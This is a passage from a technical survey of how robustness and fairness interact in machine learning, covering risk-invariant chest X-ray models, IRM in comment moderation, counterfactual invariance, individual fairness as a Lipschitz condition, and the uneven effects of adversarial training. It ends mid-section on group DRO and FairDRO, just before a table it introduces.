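Makar and D'Amour's proof in this direction covers only the best risk-invariant model, which satisfies separation. Their argument starts from an ideal population in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated. The features that reveal a patient's sex then add no information about the disease once X\* is known, so the best possible model there predicts the probability of pneumonia from X\* alone.

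This model satisfies separation because X\* has the same distribution in sick women as in sick men, and in healthy women as in healthy men. It is therefore risk-invariant. Any other risk-invariant model also has a constant loss across populations, and on the ideal population it can't do better than the X\* model. So it can't do better on any other population.

The steady model does, however, violate demographic parity, because it flags women and men at different rates. Take 1,000 patients from the training population, of whom 270 are sick women, 70 healthy women, 30 sick men and 630 healthy men. The model flags 84% of the sick and 16% of the healthy, or 238 of the 340 women (70%) and 126 of the 660 men (19%). Equalizing these two rates would mean missing more sick women or raising more false alarms among men. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant model violates parity in every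 population where sex and disease are associated, provided its average score differs between the sick and the healthy.

The steady model also fails sufficiency, the property IRM is designed to achieve when groups are treated as environments. Of the patients it flags, 95% of the women are sick but only 20% of the men are. A doctor who treated every flagged patient would treat about 100 healthy men. Anyone who calls a model invariant across the sexes therefore has to specify which quantity is invariant, because the choice affects patients.

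Invariance is also weak evidence that a model performs well. A model that labels every patient healthy satisfies separation, risk invariance and demographic parity, but misses every case of pneumonia.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested their theory on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies from patients who either definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding. They left out many healthy women to build a training population like the one in the example, in which 30% were sick, 90% of the sick were women, and 90% of the healthy were men. They also created six test populations, setting both the share of women among the sick and the share of men among the healthy to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

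The same type of neural network was trained in four ways. Three of them added a penalty for differences between the network's internal representations of men and women. The penalty was based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

| Method | What the penalty discourages | Use of sex as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Large parameters only | Strongest |
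| Conditional MMD | Differences between the sexes within each diagnosis | Some |
| Marginal MMD | Differences between the sexes overall | Reversed |
| Weighted MMD | Differences between the sexes after reweighting the data so that sex and disease are unrelated | Least |

Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The standard network was the most accurate when the association was the same as in training, but its accuracy fell quickly as the association weakened and then reversed. It also had the largest violation of equalized odds. Weighted MMD was less accurate than the standard network and conditional MMD on the training population, but more accurate than either on the populations least like the training population.

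Across the four methods, models with a more stable loss came closer to equalized odds, as the theory predicts. Demographic parity didn't follow this pattern, since marginal MMD came closer to parity than weighted MMD but had a less stable loss. In a population where most women are sick, a network can equalize men's and women's average scores by lowering women's scores because they are women, which still uses the original shortcut but in the opposite direction.

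More surprising is that weighted MMD, a method from robustness research, came closer to equalized odds than conditional MMD, which aims at separation directly. The reason seems to be practical. The network trained on batches of 64 X-rays, and an average batch contained 17 sick women and 2 sick men. Conditional MMD has to compare those two groups in every batch, so its estimates are unreliable. Weighted MMD compares all the women with all the men and corrects for the imbalance with the weights

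u = P(diagnosis) × P(sex) / P(diagnosis and sex)

The weighted version counts each sick man 6.6 times and each sick woman 0.38 times. When the imbalance is extreme, a few heavily weighted patients can dominate. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional penalty on training and validation data, and switching to the weighted version if the two values differ a lot.

The experiment provides good evidence about the training methods but little about real hospitals. The researchers created the association themselves and changed nothing else between populations, so the theorem's main assumption held by design. They also studied only one disease and one protected attribute.

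### Fairness and robustness in comment moderation

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) had earlier tested IRM on comments from news sites. Human annotators had labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all the comments. A moderation system could therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity and censor harmless discussion of it.

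For each of four groups, Adragna and colleagues built populations in which half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. In one training environment, 80% of toxic comments mentioned the group and 80% of non-toxic comments did not. Both shares were 90% in the other training environment and 10% in the test environment. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the average of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates on the test data.

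| Group mentioned | Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment | Fall | Equalized-odds gap | 0.75 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | ERM | 85.3% | 48.2% | 37.1 | 49.6 | 37.2 |
| Black | IRM | 80.6% | 58.1% | 22.5 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
| Muslim | ERM | 84.7% | 48.6% | 36.1 | 48.8 | 36.6 |
| Muslim | IRM | 81.1% | 57.0% | 24.1 | 32.5 | 24.4 |
| LGBTQ | ERM | 84.4% | 55.7% | 28.7 | 38.2 | 28.7 |
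| LGBTQ | IRM | 78.7% | 60.5% | 18.2 | 23.6 | 17.7 |
| Neurodiverse | ERM | 83.0% | 63.0% | 20.0 | 26.9 | 20.2 |
| Neurodiverse | IRM | 80.3% | 62.5% | 17.8 | 25.0 | 18.8 |

IRM was fairer by this measure for all four groups and more accurate on the test data for three. These results measure the same gain twice, though Adragna and colleagues present them as gains in both fairness and robustness. The matching share fell from an average of 85% to 10%, a change of 0.75. By the arithmetic of the X-ray example, accuracy should then fall by 0.75 times the equalized-odds gap. The last column gives this prediction, which is within a percentage point of the actual fall in every row. When the populations differ only in how often a group and a label occur together, narrowing this gap is the same as reducing the loss of accuracy.

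Demographic parity was less consistent here too. The gap in toxicity predictions fell from 10.3 to 2.4 points for comments about Black people but rose from 2.3 to 4.3 points for comments about LGBTQ people.

It's also doubtful that IRM learned anything about toxicity. Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler representations of a comment, the sum of its word vectors and their average. The two point in the same direction and carry much the same meaning, but a longer comment usually has a larger sum. IRM's accuracy on the test data was 62.3% with the sum but 50% with the average, no better than guessing. It had probably relied on comment length. Length predicted toxicity about equally well in both training environments, so IRM would not have screened it out, but it could easily fail as a predictor on a site that limits how long a comment can be.

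There are two more reasons not to read much into the size of the improvement. The researchers chose training settings using results from the test environment, which a developer couldn't do for a population not yet encountered. They also estimated that a model with no dependence on the group could reach 80% accuracy, whereas IRM's best result was 62.5%.

### When the input causes the label

Pneumonia affects how an X-ray looks, so the label causes the input, but an annotator labels a comment "toxic" after reading it, so the input causes the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difference can change which fairness measure goes with robustness.

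Veitch and colleagues start from a requirement on individual predictions. A model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing the attribute, and everything in the input that it affects, would leave the prediction unchanged. When the attribute is race or sex, this is known as counterfactual fairness. Nobody can observe the same person with a different race or sex, so they work out what conditions such a model must satisfy in observed data.

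| Direction of cause | Source of the association between attribute and label | What the model must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Equalized odds |
| Input causes label | Common cause | Demographic parity |
| Input causes label | Selection of which examples enter the data | Equalized odds |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is accounted for, the parts of the input it doesn't affect contain everything useful for predicting the label.

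One of their examples is a model that predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, where the review's sentiment shouldn't matter. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written. Readers mark 90% of well-written positive reviews as helpful and 70% of well-written negative ones. For badly written reviews, the figures are 40% and 20%. The 20-point difference arises because books attract more positive reviews and book buyers click "helpful" more readily.

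A model that uses only the quality of the writing will predict "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so demographic parity holds. Equalized odds fails because, among reviews that readers found helpful, the model identifies 69% of the positive ones and 78% of the negative ones. To equalize these rates, a developer would have to make the model respond to sentiment or make it less accurate.

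The X-ray proof does not work here because the cell losses are no longer fixed. If the site starts selling fewer books, the 20-point difference changes, and so does the proportion of positive, helpful reviews that are well written. Veitch and colleagues still guarantee that, among counterfactually invariant models, the one with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss in a population where only the spurious association has changed. When the input causes the label and a common cause creates the association, this guarantee requires a purely spurious association and additive effects, like the 20 points here.

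In experiments on Amazon reviews, the fairness penalty that matched the causal direction gave the most robust models. When the task was to predict a product's category, which influences what reviewers write, a demographic parity penalty was the wrong choice and made the model more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones. The model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance on one of the test populations when trained without a penalty.

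A model that satisfies equalized odds or demographic parity may still not be counterfactually invariant, because both conditions are necessary but neither is sufficient. A counterfactually invariant model also isn't always the best one to use. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment then has to ignore detail, because sentiment affects it, even if detail is useful in every population.

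Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could be the fundamental notion, with the causal structure determining which group measure to enforce. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound. Makar and D'Amour avoid relying on counterfactuals because it is unclear what it means to change someone's sex or race while changing nothing else about them. Their theorem requires only risk invariance, which is a weaker condition, but covers fewer situations.

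### Where the assumptions fail

A disease can look different in different groups, as with Makar and D'Amour's example of heart conditions, which appear very differently in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls this "presentation shift". Separation would still keep the loss constant as the proportion of children changed, because that proof needs only fixed losses in each cell. But the features of the disease would no longer be independent of age, so the best risk-invariant model might not satisfy separation. Equalizing the error rates could then mean discarding signs of disease that are reliable in adults.

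A new population may also differ in several ways at once. *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learns from photographs to recognise whether someone in a kitchen is cooking. Most of the men in the photographs are not cooking, but the model is then given artworks in which most of the men are. The theorem allows for the change in the association between sex and cooking, but not for the change in the style of the pictures. In the X-ray example, a new scanner might raise the steady model's error on women from 16% to 24% and leave its error on men unchanged. The model would then lose both its fairness and its constant risk, so fairness at one hospital may not carry over to the next.

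Zhao and colleagues try to prepare a model for both changes by generating extra training images. Their method separates each image into content, style and sensitive attribute, then recombines the content with other styles and attributes. It outperformed earlier methods on four benchmarks, but it assumes that content and sensitive features keep the same meaning everywhere, so it wouldn't solve the electrocardiogram problem.

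Work from 2026 extends the theory to changes in how common the label is. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalized odds still holds if a disease becomes more or less common within each group, as long as the group's sick members look the same as before and so do its healthy members. Total error can still change. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives a formula for the risk of a model that satisfies separation, and this risk depends only on the model's performance for each label and on how common each label is. If a model misses 10% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy in both sexes, its total error is 17% when 30% of patients are sick and 15% when half are.

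*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that a model satisfies equalized odds if its internal representations have the same distribution across groups within each outcome class. This supports the idea behind conditional MMD, but it is still difficult to estimate those distributions from two sick men per batch. If the data contain no sick men, nobody can check whether the model treats them like sick women.

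These theorems also assume the recorded labels are correct, so they don't protect against biased labels. If doctors missed pneumonia in some women, a model that repeats their mistake could satisfy separation and keep the same measured loss in every population. Creager and colleagues point out more generally that better learning algorithms may not be able to undo unfairness in how people defined a task or collected its data.

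## Does resisting small input changes make a model fairer?

A lender's model might accept an applicant who earns $40,100 a year and reject one who earns $40,000 and is otherwise identical. A robustness researcher would object that a trivial change in the input altered the decision, while a fairness researcher would object that the lender treated two similar people differently. Both would limit how much a prediction may change when the input changes slightly. But they often disagree about which changes count as slight, and a model that resists the wrong kind of small change may be no fairer.

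### Individual fairness as a limit on sensitivity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned individual fairness into a mathematical condition. It starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is near 0 if they are alike for the task and near 1 if they are very different. A model M assigns each person a probability of each outcome and must satisfy

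D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For yes-or-no decisions, D can simply be the difference between the two acceptance probabilities. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may then have acceptance probabilities of 60% and 64%, but not 60% and 70%.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and robustness researchers use the same form to limit a model's sensitivity:

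|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here h(x) is the model's score for input x, and L is a constant. Suppose L is 2 and the model accepts anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant who scores 0.7 stays accepted after any input change smaller than 0.1, because such a change changes the score by less than 0.2.

Individual fairness is broader than resistance to attack because it covers every pair of people, however different, while an attacker can only reach inputs close to the original. It also rules out a sharp cut-off, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it would have acceptance probabilities of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the model decide partly at random, so that the probability of acceptance can rise gradually.

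A useless model, such as one that accepts each applicant with a probability of 50%, can easily meet the condition. In the framework, the lender therefore chooses the model that best serves its own interests from those that meet the condition. Standard optimization software can solve this problem.

### Pixels or people

Whether this makes a model fairer depends on how the distance between people is measured. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They concede that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. Robustness researchers mostly avoid the problem by measuring distance directly in the data, for example by the largest change to any pixel. But as *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out, an input only represents a person, and may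 do so badly.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, show how far apart the two kinds of distance can be. In their example, gender affects education, and both affect income. With G equal to 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and in arbitrary units,

education = G + e
income = G + 2 × education + i

where e and i are a person's own talents for education and for earning. Take a man whose education and income are both 1, so that e is 0 and i is −2. A woman with the same talents would have an education of 0 and an income of −2. If distance is the sum of the differences in education and income, the two are 4 units apart. A developer who counts people as similar only within 0.1 units would place no limit on how differently a model treats them.

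Removing gender from the model's inputs wouldn't solve this. A model that scores people by income alone still gives the man a score of 1 and the woman a score of −2.

### Building fairness into the distance

One remedy is to make changes in the sensitive attribute count for little or nothing. Yurochkin and colleagues (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, do this with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), but with a different uncertainty set from the ones described earlier. Instead of reweighting the training examples, the imaginary opponent alters them. The developer solves

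min over h of [ max over P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε of the average loss of h on P ]

where Pₙ is the training data and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that people must move to turn one population into the other. With 100 applicants and an ε of 0.01, the opponent can move one applicant by a distance of 1 or all of them by 0.01. Moves along a sensitive direction are cheap, so a model that relies on gender or race gives the opponent an inexpensive way to raise its loss. Yurochkin and colleagues solve the problem with algorithms borrowed from adversarial training. Their objective encourages individual fairness but limits an average loss, whereas Dwork and colleagues limit the difference in treatment for each pair.

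Ehyaei and colleagues extend the idea to attributes that affect other features. They call a person's counterfactual versions with a different sensitive attribute "twins". They define a distance that is zero between twins and stays small after a small change in any non-sensitive trait. In the example above, this means comparing people by e and i instead of by education and income. Many earlier theorems about DRO assume that only identical points are at distance zero, so the paper proves new versions for this distance.

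For linear causal models and several common losses, the worst-case loss then has a simple form:

average over people of the highest loss among their twins + δ × sensitivity to non-sensitive traits

where δ is the size of the opponent's budget. The first part measures fairness and the second is ordinary robustness, so a developer who removes only the second kind of sensitivity has dealt with half the problem.

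If a model in the example computes its score as a × G + b × education + c × income, changing a woman into her male twin raises the score by a + b + 3c. Scoring by income alone (c = 1) therefore puts the male twin 3 points higher. The developer could remove this gap by setting a to −3, but the model would then be using gender explicitly to offset gender's effect on income.

Some employers would object that education matters for the job regardless of why a person has less of it. Dwork and colleagues describe the opposing view, which underlies some forms of affirmative action. On that view, ordinary measures of merit miss potential that people couldn't develop because they had unequal access to resources. Choosing a distance means taking a side in this dispute, and neither robustness theory nor the training data can settle it.

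Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method on census records, the COMPAS reoffending data and synthetic data, repeating the experiments with 100 random seeds. They measured the share of people for whom some similar person would get a different decision. In every setting, this share was lower with their method than with ERM, ordinary adversarial training or a third method, though their method was slightly less accurate than ERM. The same distance defined similarity in both training and testing, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. For the real datasets, that distance came from a linear causal model that the researchers fitted themselves, and the experiment couldn't test whether the model's twins were realistic.

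A simpler test changes only the sensitive fields in a person's record. In *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) measured the largest change in predicted probability that this could produce. They report that, across fourteen benchmark datasets, models were most accurate for the people whose predictions changed least. For eight of the datasets, however, the models never used the sensitive fields, so every change was zero and no correlation could be measured. The income-only model would also pass this test, because the test doesn't change income.

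### Word substitutions

Resistance to small changes can reduce unfairness even if nobody designed the measure of distance between inputs with fairness in mind. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained text classifiers with methods that can certify, for a given sentence, that replacing words with close substitutes will not change the prediction. They applied these methods to online comments labelled for toxicity, some of which mentioned a gender or sexual orientation. Their unfairness score adds up how far each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from the overall rates, so zero means equalized odds holds. Robust training cut the score from 0.508 to 0.184 for one network and from 0.553 to 0.286 for BERT, a language model.

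The substitutes did not include swaps such as "boy" for "girl", but the robust models still gave less weight to gendered words. Adding such swaps made the scores worse (0.237 and 0.347). The researchers suspect this is because the list covered words for men and women but none for sexual orientation or non-binary people. In a second task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, robust training alone barely helped (from 0.131 to 0.127 for the first network), but the gendered swaps helped more (0.104).

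Part of the improvement on toxicity may not reflect greater fairness. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that their score, like other equalized-odds measures, ignores how well a model detects toxic comments. The first network's differences in false-positive rates fell almost to zero, which would also happen if the network flagged hardly any comments.

### Similar treatment can leave groups far apart

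Two groups can have very different acceptance rates even if the distance measure is right and the model always treats similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap can be as large as the earthmover (Wasserstein) distance between the groups, but no larger. Individual fairness therefore guarantees near-equal acceptance rates only if the groups are already close by that measure.

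Their main example concerns loan offers. Suppose a population of 1,000 has a minority of 100 people and a majority of 900. Ninety people in each group have low credit scores, which leaves 10 people in the minority and 810 in the majority with high scores. Two people with the same kind of score are close together, and two people with different kinds are at a distance of 1. A lender may then show its better offer only to people with high scores, so 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. This gap of 80 percentage points equals the earthmover distance between the groups, since 80% of the minority would have to move from low to high scores to match the majority.

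This leaves room for abuse. A lender that wanted to avoid minority customers could replace the worse offer with an insulting message. The lender would then drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while treating everyone with a low score alike. To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues suggest also requiring equal acceptance rates, and relaxing the limit on how differently members of different groups can be treated.

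### Adversarial training and its uneven effects

Most work on small input changes has a different aim, which is to stop attackers. The dominant defence is adversarial training, which minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause on each example:

min over h of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input and ε is its maximum size. Developers usually approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD):

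1. Take a training example and calculate how each part of the input affects the loss.
2. Move each part a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any part has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat these steps several times, then update the model to reduce its loss on the altered example.

The objective is an average over examples, so large gains on some can outweigh losses on others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that this happens with CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images for each of its ten kinds of object. Their attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

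| Class | Error on original images, standard training | Error on original images, adversarial training | Error under attack, standard training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

On original images, adversarial training widened the gap in error rate between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points and made cats three times as likely to be misclassified. Under attack, the gap grew from zero to 48.4 points. This is less clearly a loss, because the gap started at zero only because the standard model got every attacked image wrong, and adversarial training reduced the error for both classes.

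Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes whose values follow bell curves, one wider than the other. Suppose the narrow class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A model picks a threshold and assigns everything above it to the wide class. The threshold with the lowest average error is −0.34.

If an attacker can move any value by up to 1, they will push each value toward the other class, which in effect centres the two curves on −1 and 1. The best threshold for these shifted curves is 0.24, which is further into the wide class's range.

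| | Threshold −0.34 (standard) | Threshold 0.24 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow class, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Wide class, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Narrow class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Wide class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average error under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The robust threshold lowers the average error under attack entirely at the expense of the wide class, whose error rises with or without an attack. Xu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, training for robustness always raises the harder class's error on unaltered data and lowers the easier class's. Real image classes are more complicated. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, for instance, the cat class did gain some protection from attack.

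### How general are the class gaps?

Two other groups found similar gaps between classes at about the same time. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that even ordinary models have these gaps and that adversarial training usually widens them. Mostly the same classes did badly across network designs and training settings, which suggests that the cause lies in the images. Cats and dogs look alike, for example, so a small change is more likely to make a model confuse them. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy under attack across classes in six image datasets. The gap was about 6 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 80 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

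A better defence doesn't necessarily widen the gap in accuracy between classes. Tian and colleagues compared four versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the same PGD attack. From the weakest version to the strongest, average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.7%, and accuracy on cats rose from 25.3% to 34.5%. The gap between cats and cars hardly changed, going from 46.3 to 44.8 percentage points.

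More recent evidence is mixed. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 22 published robust models class by class. The score uses the gap between a model's confidence in the right answer and in the runner-up to set a lower limit on the input change needed to alter its prediction. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, and Shah and colleagues conclude that improving robustness may worsen fairness.

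Their figures support a more favourable reading. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap has class scores from 0.047 to 0.158, while the one with the highest average has scores from 0.335 to 0.654. The second model's gap is almost three times as large, yet its lowest class score is more than twice the first model's highest. The scores also depend heavily on how confident a model is. Two models are almost equally accurate under attack, at 73.7% and 72.9%, but have average scores of 0.105 and 0.488. Some of the variation in gaps may therefore reflect differences in confidence rather than protection.

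Several training methods try to reduce the gaps between classes. Xu and colleagues limit how far any class's error may exceed the average, with separate limits for mistakes on original images and for correct predictions that an attacker can overturn. Shah and colleagues list later methods, including one from 2024 that uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO), one from 2025 that penalizes the pattern of confusion between classes, and one from 2026 based on wider margins.

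### Classes are not groups of people

This literature uses "fairness" to mean equality between output classes, such as cats and cars, rather than between protected groups. In the pneumonia example, the classes are sick and healthy, while the groups are women and men. A model that misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones has a 25-point gap between classes, but it satisfies equalized odds if those rates are the same for both sexes. Another model could have equal error rates for sick and healthy patients overall and still miss a far larger share of sick men than sick women. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but experiments on animals and vehicles can't show whether it would.

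Few of these studies examine protected groups directly. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, cite two from 2021 that do. Nanda and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Robustness*, audited whether some protected groups are more susceptible to attack than others. Sooksatra and Rivas found that, on census data, adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds.

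Rivas and Frank's results show that a single figure for each group can be misleading. In their income-prediction task, an attack on an ordinary logistic regression model overturned 19% of its correct predictions for men and 6% of those for women. But most correct predictions for women were of low income. Among high earners whom the model had identified correctly, the true-positive rates imply that the attack overturned about 29% of predictions for women and 20% for men. After adversarial training, both figures were below 5%.

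### The income experiment

Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the Adult Income dataset, which contains 45,222 complete census records, and ran each experiment with three random seeds that also changed how the data was split. Neither model received a person's sex as an input. The attacker could change six numeric fields, including age, years of education and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, but could not change categorical fields such as occupation and marital status.

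The experiment compared empirical risk minimization (ERM), adversarial training, and adversarial training with a parity budget. The budget, τ, caps the squared difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women on attacked training data. A τ of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points.

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners. The parity gap is the rate of high-income predictions for men minus the rate for women, and the true-positive gap is the same difference among actual high earners.

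| Model and data | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original | ERM | 76.5% | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| | Adversarial | 74.0% | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| | Adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 9.1 | −3.0 |
| Logistic regression, attacked | ERM | 64.1% | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| | Adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| | Adversarial with budget | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
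| Neural network, original | ERM | 78.3% | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| | Adversarial | 77.5% | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| | Adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 10.0 | −8.7 |
| Neural network, attacked | ERM | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| | Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| | Adversarial with budget | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training made the models much more accurate under attack and kept the attack from adding much to the disparity. With logistic regression, the attack widened the parity gap by 4.91 points after ERM but by only 0.70 points after adversarial training. On the original data, however, adversarial training narrowed the gap only slightly, from 18.95 to 18.48 points.

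The choice of distance helps explain why. The attacker's small changes never turned a man's record into one typical of a woman, because they left occupation and marital status unchanged. A model could therefore resist those changes without treating men and women more alike.

Adversarial training may have hurt high-earning women more than high-earning men. In logistic regression, it lowered the true-positive rate from 61.6% to 57.6% for men and from 49.4% to 40.2% for women, which widened the gap from 12.2 to 17.3 points. The gap varied by more than 4 points between seeds, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. For the neural network, the gap hardly changed.

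The parity budget roughly halved the parity gap, but it also gave women the higher true-positive rate. In logistic regression, men's rate fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5, so the budget worked mainly by lowering men's rate. The reversal is clearer for the neural network, where it occurred under the strongest attack with all three seeds. For logistic regression it occurred with two of the three, and the average gap of −2.7 points is smaller than the variation between seeds. With the tightest budget, 0.005, women's rate under attack was about 20 points higher than men's for logistic regression and 22.5 points higher for the neural network. Logistic regression's balanced accuracy under attack was then only 59.0%, below ERM's 64.1% with no defence.

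### Why the true-positive gap reversed

The reversal follows from how the rates fit together. Let π be the share of a group that earns more than $50,000, TPR its true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. High-income predictions go either to actual high earners or to others, so the group's rate of such predictions is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Subtract the women's rate (w) from the men's (m), then add and subtract π_m × TPR_w and (1 − π_m) × FPR_w. The result is

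parity gap = π_m × (TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − π_m) × (FPR_m − FPR_w) + (π_m − π_w) × (TPR_w − FPR_w)

The first part comes from the true-positive gap, the second from the false-positive gap, and the third from the higher share of men than women with high incomes in the data. Rivas and Frank's rates imply that these shares are about 31% for men and 11% for women. The parts for logistic regression on the original data are as follows, in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding.

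| Part of the parity gap | Adversarial training | With the budget |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive gap | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| False-positive gap | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Different shares of high earners | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Total | 18.5 | 9.1 |

The third part is positive for any model that identifies high-earning women better than chance. For the total to be zero, the first two parts must add up to a negative number, so men must have a lower true-positive rate than women, a lower false-positive rate, or both. The false-positive rate can contribute little, because women's is only 2.5% and men's can't fall below zero. If women's rates stayed the same, men's true-positive rate would have to be about 21 points lower than women's. The tightest budget came close to this, with a parity gap of 1.3 points and a true-positive gap of −17.9 points.

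Rivas and Frank prove that the true-positive gap can take any value even when the parity gap is zero. In the extreme case, half of each group is qualified, and a model accepts all the qualified people in one group and all the unqualified people in the other. Both acceptance rates are 50%, but the true-positive rates are 100% and 0%.

The experiment covers one old dataset with two recorded sexes, and three seeds are too few to locate the budget at which the reversal begins. The attack is also artificial in that it could change someone's years of education without changing the matching education category. The version used in training could move a field by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the nominal limit. Rivas and Frank did not test ERM with a parity budget, so their results don't show whether adversarial training contributed to the reversal. The identity holds for any training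 method, so a tight enough budget would force the same choice on an ERM model.

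## Why can the worst-off group gain while unfairness remains?

In the income experiment, limiting the gap between men and women worked largely by lowering men's true-positive rate. Training for the worst group has a different weakness, because it does not limit the gap.

Suppose a hospital's screening model makes mistakes on 12% of men and 20% of women. Its developer tries two changes that don't affect the women's results. One makes the model worse for men and the other makes it better.

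| | Original | Levelled-down | Men-only upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, men | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| Error, women | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Gap | 8 points | none | 16 points |
| Average of the two groups | 16% | 20% | 12% |

Group DRO scores all three models at 20%. A developer who wants equal error rates would choose the levelled-down model, which helps nobody, while one who wants the lowest average error would choose the men-only upgrade, which has the largest gap. The gap can also grow while women gain. Cutting the original model's error rates to 18% for women and 2% for men would double the gap from 8 points to 16.

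The two targets converge as errors become rare. An error rate can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed the worst group's error. If that error is 2%, the gap is at most 2 points. But this limit applies only to the type of error the developer measures. If 1% of women have the disease, a model could miss every case among women and still have an error rate of 1% for them. The gap in true-positive rates could then be as large as 100 points.

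### Adding the gap to the objective

Worst-case training can take the gap into account if the developer changes the uncertainty set. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, introduced a method called FairDRO, in which the imaginary opponent may give some groups a negative weight. For K groups with losses L₁ to L_K, the weights q₁ to q_K must add up to 1, and the average of (Kq_a − 1)² must be at most ρ. Then

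max over q of [ q₁L₁ + … + q_K L_K ] = L̄ + √(ρ × V)

where L̄ is the plain average of the group losses and V is their variance. Jung and colleagues took this identity from research on robustness to new environments.

We can derive this by writing each weight as 1/K + v_a. The v's add up to zero, so the weighted loss is L̄ plus the sum of v_a × (L_a − L̄). ρ limits the sum of the squared v's to at most ρ/K. Under this limit, the opponent maximizes the weighted loss by making each v_a proportional to L_a − L̄, which raises the loss above L̄ by √(ρ × V).

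With two groups, √V is half the gap, so the developer minimizes the average loss plus √ρ/2 times the gap. The table shows the three screening models' scores for different values of ρ, where lower is better.

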